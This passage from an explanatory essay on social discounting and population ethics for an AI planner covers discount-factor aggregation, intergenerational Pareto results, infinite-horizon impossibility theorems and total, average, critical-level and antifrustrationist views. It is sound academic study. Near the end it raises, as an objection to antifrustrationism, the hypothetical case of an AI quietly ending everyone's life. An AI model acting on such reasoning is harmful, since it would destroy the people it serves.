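The AI's discount factor is 0.94 over the first year. It rises to about 0.979 between year 50 and year 51, because by then the farmer hardly cares about either year and nearly all the remaining value comes from the doctor.

The AI's plans are therefore not time-consistent. Suppose it can open a grain store in year 50 for a benefit of 100, or in year 51 for a benefit of 105. Today, it values the later benefit at 105 × 0.979, or about 103, in year-50 terms, so it plans to wait. If it applies the same formula afresh in year 50, it values the later benefit at only 105 × 0.94, or about 99, so it opens the store at once, even though it has learned nothing new.

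Other weights don't solve the problem. With a constant factor, the fraction of value left after two years is the square of the fraction left after one. The square of 0.94 is 0.8836, but the average of 0.90² and 0.98² is 0.8852. In general, if the farmer's weight is w and the doctor's is 1 − w, the gap is

w(1 − w)(0.98 − 0.90)²

which is zero only if one of them has all the weight.

Economists have found versions of this result in several settings. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied how to divide resources efficiently among people who differ in patience. Under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the group acts like one person whose discount rate falls over time, even if every member's rate is constant. In their working paper, they concluded that such a group should not use exponential discounting for its joint investments. *Discounting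 under Disagreement* adds that the group's rate approaches that of its most patient member.

Stéphane Zuber considered people who each have their own consumption. According to Hayashi and Lombardi's *Social discount rate* (2020), he found that if everyone discounts exponentially and the group must do so too, the Pareto principle requires either that all members be equally patient or that one of them decide everything. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, considered people who all share the same stream of consumption, as residents of a town share its air, and showed that if they differ at all in patience, any method that obeys the Pareto principle and has no dictator is time-inconsistent. According to their early abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, this holds even if everyone enjoys each year's consumption equally.

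Adding utilities also produces *present bias*. The group prefers a smaller benefit now to a larger one later, but reverses that choice when both are delayed by the same amount, as with the grain store. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on a group's behalf showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up utilities. Voting on the streams is no better, because the group can prefer stream A to B, B to C, and C to A.

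The AI could stay consistent by always counting from the year it made its first plan. *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (Ma, 2025) reports that Millner and Heal showed a group can be both time-consistent and Paretian if it doesn't have to restart the same formula each year. But the doctor would then have about 99 per cent of the weight in year 50. The doctor would gain power over the farmer by being more patient, much as accurate predictions shifted power between Alice and Bob.

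Hayashi and Lombardi consider the extreme case of one patient person and one who cares only about today. Every efficient plan gives the impatient person something on the first day and nothing afterwards. They doubt that a planner could keep to such a plan on the second day, when that person has nothing. The objection is stronger if the years are generations, because the people who go without in year 50 never agreed to the plan.

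### Asking the later generations too

These results apply the Pareto principle to the people of one generation at a time. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) weaken the principle so that the planner must follow a unanimous preference only if everyone now alive and everyone who will live later shares it. If everyone now alive wants to strip the forest but later generations don't, the planner may refuse.

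In the model, the same number of people live in each period, and each lives for one period. Everyone has a successor with the same tastes and patience. People care about their own period and later ones but not the past. The planner must use one constant discount factor and give positive weight to every person in every generation. By Harsanyi's theorem, its objective is then a weighted sum of the utilities of all present and future people.

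If we consider only the farmer's family, each generation has a discount factor of 0.90 per period, while the planner's is 0.95. The first farmer has a weight of 1 and values the second period at 0.90, so the planner gives the second farmer a weight of 0.05 to reach 0.95. In the third period, the first farmer's concern contributes 0.81 and the second's contributes 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The planner needs 0.95² = 0.9025, so it gives the third farmer a weight of 0.0475. It can set the weight of every later generation in the same way.

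This works because each later farmer adds weight only to their own period and those after it. But the planner can only add weight, and a factor below 0.90 would require giving the second farmer a negative weight.

Now add the doctor's family, and suppose the farmers care only about the settlement's supply of bread and the doctors only about its supply of medicine. The first doctor values the next period's medicine at 0.98 times this period's. The second doctor must also have a positive weight, so the planner's factor for medicine must be above 0.98. The planner uses the same factor for everything, so its factor for bread must be above 0.98 too, although no farmer is nearly that patient.

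A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 would reject some projects that everyone wants. Suppose a project takes 97 units of medicine from the first period and adds 100 to the second. The first doctor, whose discount factor is 0.98, values the later 100 units at 98 and so gains. The second doctor gains 100 units. If the project also adds a tiny amount of bread and medicine in every period, nobody is indifferent and everyone in every generation wants it. But the planner values the 100 units at only 95, less than the 97 given up, and rejects the project.

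Feng and Ke's main theorem covers more general kinds of discounting. It assumes that

- each person's factor from one period to the next stays the same or rises as the periods become more distant, and never exceeds some fixed limit;
- nobody's utility function for a single period can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of other people's;
- the planner's utility function for a single period is a weighted average of everyone's, with all the weights positive.

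A person's *long-run* factor is the value their discount factor approaches in distant periods. If the planner's factor is above everyone's long-run factor, the planner satisfies the weakened Pareto principle and ignores nobody. If it is below the highest long-run factor, the planner breaks the principle once there are enough generations. When everyone discounts exponentially, the number of generations doesn't matter, and the planner can satisfy the principle and ignore nobody only if it is more patient than the most patient person.

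The second assumption matters a great deal. If everyone has the same tastes, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. When only some people share tastes, Feng and Ke group people by taste and find the least patient member of each group. The planner must be more patient than the most patient of those members.

The weaker limit for people with the same tastes can leave patient people with almost no influence. Suppose both families have the same tastes and the planner's factor is 0.95. The first doctor's concern for distant periods shrinks by 2 per cent each period, and the planner's by 5 per cent. To keep the doctor's concern from exceeding the planner's own, the planner must give the doctor less than 5 per cent of the first generation's weight if the series lasts 100 periods, and less than one in five million if it lasts 500. Even a share this small meets Feng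 and Ke's requirement, because it is positive. If the series has no end, no positive share is small enough, and the planner must again be at least as patient as the most patient person.

Feng and Ke think their theorem can justify a discount rate near zero, like the one Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It does so only if somebody is already that patient. One resident with unusual tastes and a discount factor of 0.999 would push the whole settlement's factor above 0.999, however many people disagreed. That resident would have a lot of influence over the discount factor but would not be a dictator, because the planner's tastes could still be close to the majority's.

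The theorem also leaves largely open how later people share the weight. With a planner's factor of 0.99 and equal weights for the first farmer and doctor, the second farmer gets nine times the weight of the second doctor (0.045 against 0.005), because the first doctor's concern already provides most of what the second doctor needs. Bread and medicine still count equally in every period, but people do not all get equal weight.

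### Averages and medians

A society more patient than all its living members may seem to ignore their preferences. Billot and Qu argue in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency* that society's discount factor should instead be an average of individuals' discount factors. They think the ordinary Pareto principle is a poor guide when people differ in both tastes and patience, because people can then agree for conflicting reasons, as in Mongin's bridge example.

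In their example, Ana and Bob are deciding whether to have a child. In the numbers below, the two have equal weight and having no child counts as 0.

| | Child is young | Child is grown | Factor for the later period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2 | 0.99 | −0.02 |
| Bob | −1.9 | 18 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.03 | 8 | any | above 0 |

Ana would enjoy the baby but worries about the adult. Bob dreads the baby and would love having a grown child, but hardly cares about anything so far away. Both say no. Yet their average enjoyment is positive in both periods, so the household should say yes whatever its patience. (The child has no row in this table.)

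Billot and Qu would respect a unanimous preference only if people would still hold it after swapping discount factors. Bob's refusal fails this test, because with Ana's patience he would want the child. Under this rule, society's enjoyment of each period is a weighted average of its members', and so is the value it puts on each future period. But averaging the farmer's and the doctor's valuations caused the trouble with the grain store. To get a constant factor, Billot and Qu apply the rule only to options that differ in the first two periods, and then require society to treat every later pair of neighbouring periods the same way. If the farmer and the doctor have equal weights, the factor is then always 0.94.

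Hayashi and Lombardi start from nearly the same idea. Society must follow a unanimous preference if everyone would still hold it after replacing their own discount factor with any other member's. They defend this by arguing that upbringing and poverty affect patience, so it isn't purely a matter of taste and society shares responsibility for it. But they apply the condition to all options, and reach the opposite conclusion about averages. If people have different discount factors and sufficiently different tastes, society's constant factor must equal one member's factor.

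For example, a three-year project could give everyone 883 units of utility this year, take 1,880 from them next year and give them 1,000 the year after.

| Discount factor | Value of the project |
|---|---|
| 0.90 (farmer) | 883 − 1,692 + 810 = 1 |
| 0.98 (doctor) | 883 − 1,842.4 + 960.4 = 1 |
| 0.94 (average) | 883 − 1,767.2 + 883.6 = −0.6 |

The farmer and the doctor both want the project, and would still want it if they swapped discount factors, but a planner who uses the average factor rejects it. Billot and Qu's restricted rule allows this because the project affects three years rather than two. This may be acceptable for the sake of a compromise, since the stakes are small relative to the sums involved, but the planner is still rejecting a project that everyone wants under either discount factor.

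Hayashi and Lombardi then add that it shouldn't matter who holds which preferences, and that small changes in people's preferences shouldn't cause jumps in society's. Everyone's enjoyment of each period then gets equal weight, and society always takes the discount factor at a fixed position in the ranking from least to most patient, which could be the lowest, the highest or the median. If the builder's factor is 0.95, the median of the three adults' factors is 0.95. One practical advantage of the median is that someone who exaggerates usually can't move it, whereas they can pull an average towards their own view. Hayashi and Lombardi mention a proof by Anke Gerber that, under some assumptions, not even a group of voters can gain by misreporting their factors. This doesn't contradict Jackson and Yariv's result about voting, because people here vote on a single number rather than on whole streams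 of consumption.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to distant people.

| Rule for the three adults | Yearly factor | Present value of a benefit of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.943 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Feng and Ke, with different tastes | Above 0.98 | More than 13 |

Billot and Qu's average also depends on which periods society compares. They show that the present and any one later period would work as well as the first two years, and the theory does not determine which pair to use. If the farmer and the doctor average how much they value a benefit fifty years away, the constant factor that matches the result is about 0.967 instead of 0.94. A benefit a century away then counts for about seventeen times as much as it does with 0.94.

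The average and the median combine the opinions of people who, in these models, live for ever. They are reasonable ways to settle how a group should spend its own money over its own lifetime. But if the doctor's great-grandchildren have rows of their own, the farmer's impatience about their food is an opinion about other people's lives. Feng and Ke's method gives the great-grandchildren a say, which averaging the farmer's opinion with the doctor's opinion does not. Feng and Ke note that some economists go further and leave out the living's concern for later generations altogether. Each person's row then covers only how their own life goes, and the planner's discount factor is the weight of one generation relative to the one before, which an impartial planner would set at 1.

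### A series with no end

A factor of 1 causes no difficulty if the number of generations is finite. But the AI can't identify the last generation, and any cutoff date would be arbitrary, so economists often treat the series as infinite.

Arrow's conditions, which always produce a dictator in a finite group, don't have to produce one here. Peter Fishburn pointed this out in 1970, and Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the structure behind it in 1972. Call a group *decisive* if society prefers one option to another whenever everyone in the group does. Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, set out what Arrow's conditions imply about such groups:

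- a group with no members is not decisive;
- if we divide everyone into two groups, one of the two is decisive;
- if two groups are decisive, so are the people who belong to both.

With three people, these rules make one person a dictator. Either the farmer alone is decisive or the doctor and the builder together are. If the doctor and the builder are, then either the doctor alone is decisive or the farmer and the builder together are. In the last case, the builder belongs to both decisive pairs and so is decisive alone.

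With infinitely many generations, we can keep dividing them forever without reaching a single one. If a method makes every group that leaves out only finitely many generations decisive, no generation is a dictator. But for every way of dividing the series in two, such as into odd-numbered and even-numbered generations, the method must also decide which part is decisive. Bossert and Suzumura explain that nobody can define such a method explicitly. Mathematicians can only prove that one exists, so a designer couldn't program it. The method would also hardly count everyone, because if the first million generations wanted one thing and all later generations wanted another, the first million would always lose.

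### Why the first generation takes over

In 1978 John Ferejohn and Talbot Page added a condition called *stationarity*, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans had introduced for a related problem. If two plans give the first generation the same thing, society must rank them as it would if we deleted the first period and moved everything else one period earlier. Suppose both plans start with a generation of wheat, followed by orchards for ever in one and pasture for ever in the other. If society prefers the plan with orchards, it must also prefer orchards for ever to pasture for ever when both start immediately. This condition seems harmless, and adding up utilities with any constant discount factor satisfies it.

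Ferejohn and Page showed that if a method satisfies Arrow's conditions and stationarity, the first generation must be a dictator. Three plans illustrate the argument in an example where every generation cares only about its own crop and prefers wheat to oats.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | wheat | wheat | oats | wheat | oats | … |
| Plan Q | wheat | oats | wheat | oats | wheat | … |
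| Plan R | oats | wheat | oats | wheat | oats | … |

Plans P and Q both start with wheat. Deleting the first period turns P into Q and Q into R. So by stationarity, society prefers P to Q if and only if it prefers Q to R.

If the first generation is not a dictator, all the later generations together are decisive. The whole series can also be divided into even-numbered and odd-numbered generations.

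If the even-numbered generations are decisive, society prefers P to Q, because P gives those generations wheat. By stationarity, society also prefers Q to R. But the even-numbered generations prefer R to Q, so society must prefer R to Q as well, which is a contradiction.

If the odd-numbered generations are decisive, so are generations 3, 5, 7 and so on, since they belong both to the odd group and to the group of all later generations. These generations prefer Q to P, so society does too, and by stationarity society prefers R to Q. But these generations get wheat under Q and oats under R, so they prefer Q to R, which is again a contradiction. The first generation must therefore be a dictator.

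Only the first generation could be the dictator. If the second generation were, society would prefer P to Q and then, after the shift, R to Q. The first generation avoids this problem because stationarity applies only to plans that treat that generation alike, and it is indifferent between such plans. Stationarity treats the start and end of a series differently because we can delete the start but not the end.

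Ferejohn and Page left open whether any method satisfies all their conditions. Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does if people may have any preferences. His proof assumed only stationarity, the Pareto principle and a complete ranking. Bossert and Suzumura showed that the ranking doesn't have to be complete for the result to hold, and that restricting people to preferences about their own and later periods doesn't make such a method possible.

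Suppose odd-numbered generations prefer oats and even-numbered ones prefer wheat. The first generation also wants the third to have oats, but only as a tie-breaker when its own crop is the same. Plan A alternates wheat and oats, starting with wheat, so every generation gets the crop it likes less. Plan B also starts with wheat but gives every later generation its favourite. Everyone prefers plan B, so society must too. Deleting the first period moves each later crop up one generation, so plan B now gives every generation the crop it likes less, and plan A gives every generation its favourite. Stationarity requires society to still prefer plan B.

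Bossert and Suzumura blame the way Ferejohn and Page stated stationarity. Their statement of it moves the crops one generation earlier but leaves the preferences where they were, so people judge food meant for somebody else. Some methods satisfy this version if each generation cares only about its own period, but they are odd. One applies the first generation's tastes to everybody's crops.

Bossert and Suzumura therefore delete the first generation's preferences along with its period. Suppose again that each generation cares only about its own period, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then exactly one method satisfies this version of the condition together with Arrow's other conditions. The first generation decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on. Society would therefore choose a crop that ruins the soil forever if the first generation slightly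 preferred it.

In *Quasi-stationary social welfare functions*, Susumu Cato weakened stationarity further and found that some generation still dictates under several weaker versions, although a very weak one allows other methods. Comparing utilities is a more natural solution, as it was for finite groups, because the soil's later users have far more at stake than its first users. Cato notes that Packel found methods that work once utilities are comparable.

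### Equal treatment over infinite streams

With comparable utilities, the AI can add them up and multiply each generation's by a constant factor:

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

where δ (delta) is below 1. This satisfies stationarity and the Pareto principle and has no dictator. But it favours earlier people merely for being earlier. With a factor of 0.98 per generation, someone in the hundredth generation counts for about 14 per cent as much as someone in the first.

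The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that when people live shouldn't affect how much they count. But if we set the discount factor δ to 1, a plan that gives every generation 1 and a plan that gives every generation 2 both have infinite totals, so the AI couldn't tell them apart. Economists therefore state equal treatment as a condition on rankings, which requires that exchanging the utilities of some generations always produces an equally good plan.

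Taken without limits, this contradicts the Pareto principle outright. Compare two plans:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The lower plan is better for the first generation and the same for everyone else, so the Pareto principle implies that it is better. But both plans contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn one into the other by rearranging the generations. Equal treatment therefore implies that they are equally good.

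Most defenders of equal treatment therefore allow only exchanges among finitely many generations, which can't turn one of these plans into the other. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that even this weaker condition conflicts with the Pareto principle if the ranking must also be *continuous*, meaning roughly that it doesn't jump when plans change gradually.

Suppose one generation gets 1 and all the others get 0. By equal treatment, it doesn't matter which generation gets the 1. As we move the 1 further into the future, any given generation eventually gets 0, so the plans approach one that gives everybody 0. If the ranking is continuous, meaning that value can't suddenly drop at the limit of such a sequence, then a plan that benefits one generation is no better than a plan that benefits nobody, which violates the Pareto principle. A defender of equal treatment can fairly reply that this kind of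 continuity already assumes that people far enough in the future hardly matter. For that defender, Diamond's theorem is a reason to drop continuity rather than equal treatment.

Dropping continuity isn't enough if the AI needs a number for each plan. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can satisfy both the Pareto principle and equal treatment under finite exchanges. To see why, let every generation get either 0 or 1, and label the generations with all the fractions between 0 and 1, using each fraction once. For any number r between 0 and 1, let plan r give 1 to the generations whose labels are below r. Raising one more generation from 0 to 1 improves plan r, so its score must go up by some amount. But for any number s above r, infinitely many labels lie between r and s, so plan s is better than even the improved plan r, though showing this may require exchanging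 two generations.

The scores therefore need a gap for every number r, and no two gaps can overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are fewer fractions.

People who want to keep equal treatment have to give up something else. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking is possible if we change what continuity means, though Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that no score can represent it. Others give up completeness. A criterion that Basu and Mitra proposed in 2007 ranks one plan above another if its total is higher up to some generation and it is at least as good for everyone after that. This criterion can compare plans with and without a sacrifice by the first ten generations that benefits all later ones, but it can't compare plans Q and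 R, because each keeps giving wheat to generations that get oats under the other.

An incomplete ranking is less of a defect for an AI than it sounds. Korinek and Balwit's socially aligned AI already works with a partial ranking, and many real choices have effects that eventually fade or permanently favour one option. Abandoning the Pareto principle would be harder to defend, because the AI could then refuse to benefit some people even when doing so would harm nobody.

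Another approach is to accept that the series might end. Hayashi and Lombardi mention that Arrow accepted discounting later people's welfare because refusing led to a contradiction, given his other assumptions. They also cite a reply by Graciela Chichilnisky, Peter Hammond and Nicholas Stern, who showed that, under two further assumptions, discounting only for the risk of extinction removes the contradiction. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of ending the settlement each year, whatever the AI does. People living a century from now then get a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the risk is constant and there is a limit on how good any life can be, the infinite sum stays finite.

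The arithmetic is the same as for a person with a discount factor of 0.99, but the AI gives those people less weight only because they may never live. If the settlement survives the century, they count in full, and the AI still endorses its earlier plans. This seems the most attractive answer for a planner that can't influence the risk. If the planner can influence it, its choices also affect how many people will ever live, and treating those who do live equally doesn't determine how many there should be.

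## When the choice decides who exists

Suppose the settlement's AI can carry out one of two plans. Under the first, two people will live there, each with a utility of 5. Under the second, three people will live there, each with a utility of 4. The totals are 10 and 12, so an AI that adds utilities picks the second plan. Subtracting 3 from every utility changes nobody's preferences, because the zero of a utility function is arbitrary, but it changes the totals to 4 and 3, so the AI picks the first plan.

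Subtracting the same amount from each person's utility lowers every plan's total equally if the population is fixed, so the ranking of plans stays the same. If the number of people varies, the subtraction lowers the total more for plans with more people, which can change the ranking. So even if everybody has agreed on the weights, Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which plan the AI should choose. Somebody also has to choose the zero point of the utility scale and justify that choice.

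### Where to put the zero

We can't find the zero from a person's choices between gambles, because that person exists however the gamble turns out. Preferences about being awake are a little more useful. If the farmer is indifferent between living through a dull, painful day and sleeping through it, we could give that day a value of zero and measure other days from it. But the farmer is judging one day in a life that already contains friends and plans, and may want to be awake for reasons that don't apply to someone who never exists.

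Philosophers usually set the zero point for wellbeing at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. People disagree about which lives fit that description. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, points to lawsuits over "wrongful life", rules about euthanasia, and groups of disabled people who regard their own lives as precious.

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, get the zero from the judgements of a planner. They describe a population by how many people are in each "position", such as a certain income and state of health. The planner ranks all such populations, and the ranking must meet three conditions:

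- it is complete and transitive;
- adding the same group of people to two populations doesn't change which of them is better;
- if one group is better than another, then enough copies of the better group, set against equally many copies of the worse one, outweigh any other difference between two populations.

Rusonik and Gilboa prove that such a planner must be adding up a number for each position. Only the unit of these numbers is arbitrary. A position has value zero if the planner is indifferent to adding somebody to it.

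This settles the zero for a planner who already knows whether each kind of life is worth adding, but most people are unsure about that. Rusonik and Gilboa don't offer the result as an argument for utilitarianism, and they have doubts about the third condition, which implies that giving enough people $1,100 a month instead of $1,000 makes up for one person's death. The planner also has to decide what to count. If a position describes one year of life, a person who lives for eighty years counts the same as two who live for forty each.

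### The total view

On the total view, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of utilities, where a life that is neither good nor bad counts as zero. Its main attraction is that it counts a new person's good the same as anyone else's. It explains why Clare should wait two months to conceive, although no particular child gains, and why it would be a great loss if an empty world replaced a long and prosperous future.

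Parfit pointed out a problem with ranking populations by total welfare. A million people with excellent lives, each at a welfare level of 80, have a total of 80 million. A hundred million people with lives barely worth living, each at 1, have a total of 100 million, so the second population ranks higher. However happy the first population is, a large enough population with lives barely worth living will rank above it. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

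Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion. They can say that a life at 1 contains more good than bad by definition, so anyone who imagines misery has imagined the wrong life. People are also bad at grasping how much more a hundred million lives amount to than one million. These are fair replies, but they make it very important to put the zero in the right place. Suppose the AI has put it 2 points too low. The hundred million lives at 1 are then at −1, and the AI has created people whose lives contain more bad than good.

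### The average view

Dividing the total by the number of people avoids the problem in the opening example. The averages are 5 and 4, or 2 and 1 after the subtraction, so the first plan ranks higher either way. The average view doesn't need a zero point. Harsanyi's impartial observer arrives at this view, and Gustafsson and Mogensen's contract among all generations leads to roughly the same one. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* adds an argument from physics. Many cosmologists think space is probably infinite, in which case the number of people probably is too, and no choice can change the total. But we can still take the average within a region and ask what it approaches as the region grows.

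Judging outcomes by average welfare has the disadvantage that the value of a new life depends on people who have nothing to do with it. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, having a child today is more likely to lower the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981. A worse case is a world where everybody is in agony, with welfare at −100. Adding people in slightly milder agony, at −90, raises the average and so counts as an improvement.

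The average view also leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, give an example that starts with ten people at 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 99/11 = 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 102/12 = 8.5, so on the average view it is better to add the person with the bad life. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* restates the problem in terms of proportions. A world where almost everyone has a good life and a tiny fraction have terrible ones would be better than a world where almost everyone has a mediocre life. The paper argues that the conclusion isn't obviously wrong when stated this way.

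The average view doesn't fully escape the repugnant conclusion either. Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson pointed out in 2021 that adding people to an existing population can bring it back. Suppose a thousand people live at −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, but adding 100,000 people at 0.1 raises it to 0.

Kalle Grill proposed in 2023 to average happiness within each generation and then add up the averages. On this view, how happy the ancient Egyptians were doesn't affect whether we should have children today. Economists who model climate policy often use similar sums, partly because they are easy to compute. Tarsney and colleagues reply that an ancient Mesoamerican would still have had to consider the happiness of Egyptians across the Atlantic, whom she could never meet. They also found a more serious fault, which the table illustrates.

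| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 21 and 31, average 26 | 30, average 30 |
| Second generation | 11, average 11 | 10 and 20, average 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

The same three people live under both plans. Under plan B, the person at 21 is born in the second generation instead of the first, and everyone is worse off by 1. Each generation's average still goes up, because that person was below average in the first generation and is above average in the second.

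### Critical levels

If the Egyptians shouldn't matter to today's choices, we might require that nobody matters to a choice that doesn't affect them. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson used conditions of this kind in their work on population, and they extended Harsanyi's theorem to choices that affect who exists. An argument along these lines needs four premises:

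- every person and the planner go by expected utility;
- the planner obeys the Pareto principle for gambles in which the same people exist whatever happens;
- once utilities are on a common scale, everyone has equal weight;
- people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to how the planner ranks the options.

The second premise has to exclude gambles that affect whether someone exists. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, quotes Blackorby et al. as saying that a person's assessment of a gamble is "meaningless if the person is not alive in all possible states".

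For any given set of people, the first three premises lead to Harsanyi's sum, but the planner might multiply it by a different number, or add a different constant, for each size of population. The fourth premise rules out most of this freedom. If an extra, unaffected person can't change how the planner compares gambles for the others, the multiplier has to be the same for every size, and each extra person has to change the constant by the same amount. The value of a population is then

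(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

where c is the *critical level*, the utility above which adding a person counts as an improvement. Without the premises about gambles, as Tarsney and colleagues note, the requirement that unaffected people don't matter leads to a slightly wider family of views, some of which give extra weight to the worse off.

The theorem doesn't determine the critical level, c. In the opening example, subtracting 3 from every utility has the same effect as raising c from 0 to 3. The problem of the zero is therefore a problem about the critical level, and a designer can't use the formula without choosing one. If the zero marks a neutral life, a critical level of 0 gives the total view.

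The argument for a higher critical level is that a life barely worth living doesn't seem to be a reason to enlarge the population. With a critical level of 3, the hundred million people at 1 count as −200 million, so that population no longer ranks above the million people at 80. But seven new people at 1 count as −14, while one new person at −10 counts as −13. Adding the person at −10 is then better than adding seven people whose lives are worth living, which is the sadistic conclusion again.

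Sakamoto thinks no critical level is comfortable. If it is low, an enormous population just above it ranks above a flourishing one. If it is high, a large and happy population just below it ranks below a single person living exactly at it. For example, with a critical level of 50, a billion people at 49 count as minus a billion, while one person at 50 counts as 0. A medium level has some of both problems. Raising the level makes the first problem milder, since a huge population of people with fairly good lives isn't obviously repugnant, but it makes the second worse.

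### Neutrality about new people

Many people think that we should make people happy but have no reason to create new people who would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this view in the 1960s and 1970s. On *person-affecting views* like his, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody, so if the adults raise no children, no child misses out. Such views fit well with an AI that serves people's preferences, because a child who is never conceived has no preferences to frustrate.

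Neutrality is hard to state consistently, though. Suppose having no child is exactly as good as having a child with utility 2, and also exactly as good as having the same child with utility 4. Then the two outcomes with the child must be equally good, although the child is better off at 4. Sakamoto proves a general version. Suppose we remove people one at a time and return each of them slightly better off. If society is indifferent at every step, everyone ends up with higher utility, but we still have to call the result no better than the start.

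A defender can say instead that a new life makes things neither better nor worse nor equally good. *Critical-range* views make this precise by using every critical level between two limits. One population is better than another only if it ranks higher at every level in that range. With a range from 0 to 5, having a child at 2 or a child at 4 is incomparable with having no child, but having the child at 4 is still better than having the child at 2.

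But neutral additions can then cancel real losses. Suppose that one settlement contains only the farmer, at 10, and another contains the farmer at 8 and a child at 4. The second is better with a critical level of 0, by 12 to 10, but the first is better with a critical level of 5, by 5 to 2. Because the ranking depends on the level, the two are incomparable. The AI is therefore allowed to take 2 from the farmer to create a child whose existence was supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy. The sadistic conclusion also returns in a weaker form, since adding one person at −10 isn't worse than adding many at 1.

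Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives think it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer. Philosophers call this difference the *asymmetry*. One defense of it is that a miserable child can complain about having been created, while a happy child who was never created doesn't exist to complain.

If only complaints count, however, the asymmetry implies that the AI should prevent a thousand births even if it expects 999 of the children to have wonderful lives and only one to have a wretched life, because the 999 good lives count for nothing. Some philosophers reply that good lives can offset bad ones without ever being a reason to have children. This gives a sensible answer here, but it means that happy lives matter after all, at least when there are miserable ones to offset. Person-affecting views also have to account for Parfit's Depletion policy, which harms nobody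 in particular.

### Counting only frustration

The philosopher Christoph Fehige went further in a 1998 essay, *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. His view, which he called *antifrustrationism*, is that what matters about preferences is that none are frustrated, so creating a new preference and satisfying it does no good. Fehige's example is a pill that makes Kate want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red. If we give her the pill and paint the tree red, she has one more satisfied preference, but we don't seem to have done her any favour.

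Fehige applied this to whole people. On this view, creating a person whose every preference is satisfied is no better than creating nobody, and creating a person with any frustrated preference is worse. This has two advantages for an AI that aims to satisfy preferences. It removes the incentive to create people who are easy to please, and it explains the asymmetry without applying different rules to happy and unhappy people. It also gives the scale a natural zero at the top instead of the middle. If complete satisfaction is 10, this is the same as a critical level of 10, so two people at 5 count as −10 and three people at 4 count as −18.

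This view therefore has the same problems as a very high critical level. If someone lives a long, happy life but never learns to play the violin as well as they wished, their existence counts as a loss because that preference was frustrated. The AI should raise a child only if this reduces other people's frustrations by more than the child's own frustrations add. An empty world would be at least as good as any other. The adults' wish for descendants would usually protect the settlement, but an AI that could quietly end everyone's life without frustrating anyone for long would have a reason to do so.

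The pill example is persuasive because Kate has plenty of other things to care about, and a wish about a tree adds nothing to her life. Someone's love for a child or for mathematics is also a preference that once didn't exist, but it is much less clear that a life full of satisfied preferences like these has no positive value.

### Efficiency with possible people

Economists who want to avoid choosing a critical level might try using the Pareto principle alone. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) offers two ways to extend efficiency, as used earlier for deals, to plans with different populations.

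Under *A-efficiency*, only people who are alive under both plans count, and one plan beats another if it is better for at least one of them and worse for none. Under *P-efficiency*, everyone who might exist counts, which requires assigning a utility to not being born. In their 2004 working paper, Golosov and colleagues compare one person who consumes 1 unit with two people who consume half a unit each. The first plan beats the second under A-efficiency because the person who is alive either way consumes more. Under P-efficiency, both plans are efficient if we assign the other person a low utility for not existing.

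Golosov and colleagues use a richer example in their 2006 slides. A parent has 100 units of food, and raising each child takes 24 units on top of what the child eats. Each person's enjoyment is the square root of the amount they eat, and the parent's utility is the sum of the parent's and children's enjoyment. In the table, everyone eats the same amount, as the parent would choose.

| Children | Each person eats | Parent's utility |
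|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 38 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.6 |

Having two children is A-efficient, since nothing is better for the parent. Having one child is also A-efficient, because the parent would gain from a second child only if the first ate less than 38, and the first child is alive under both plans and so can object. Having three is not A-efficient, because the parent and the two older children would all gain if the third didn't exist.

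If never being born has a utility of 0, having three children is P-efficient, because the third child would lose about 2.6 by not being born. If we set that utility at 3 instead, having three children isn't P-efficient, because not being born counts as better for the third child. Applying P-efficiency therefore requires the same kind of judgement as setting a critical level.

A-efficiency doesn't need that judgement, but the comparisons behind it can go in a circle. Larry Temkin showed this in 1987 with three plans, each better than the next for just one person. Sakamoto requires much more support for each comparison and still finds a circle. The table lists six plans for three possible people, with a dash where a person doesn't exist.

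| Plan | Ida | Leo | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
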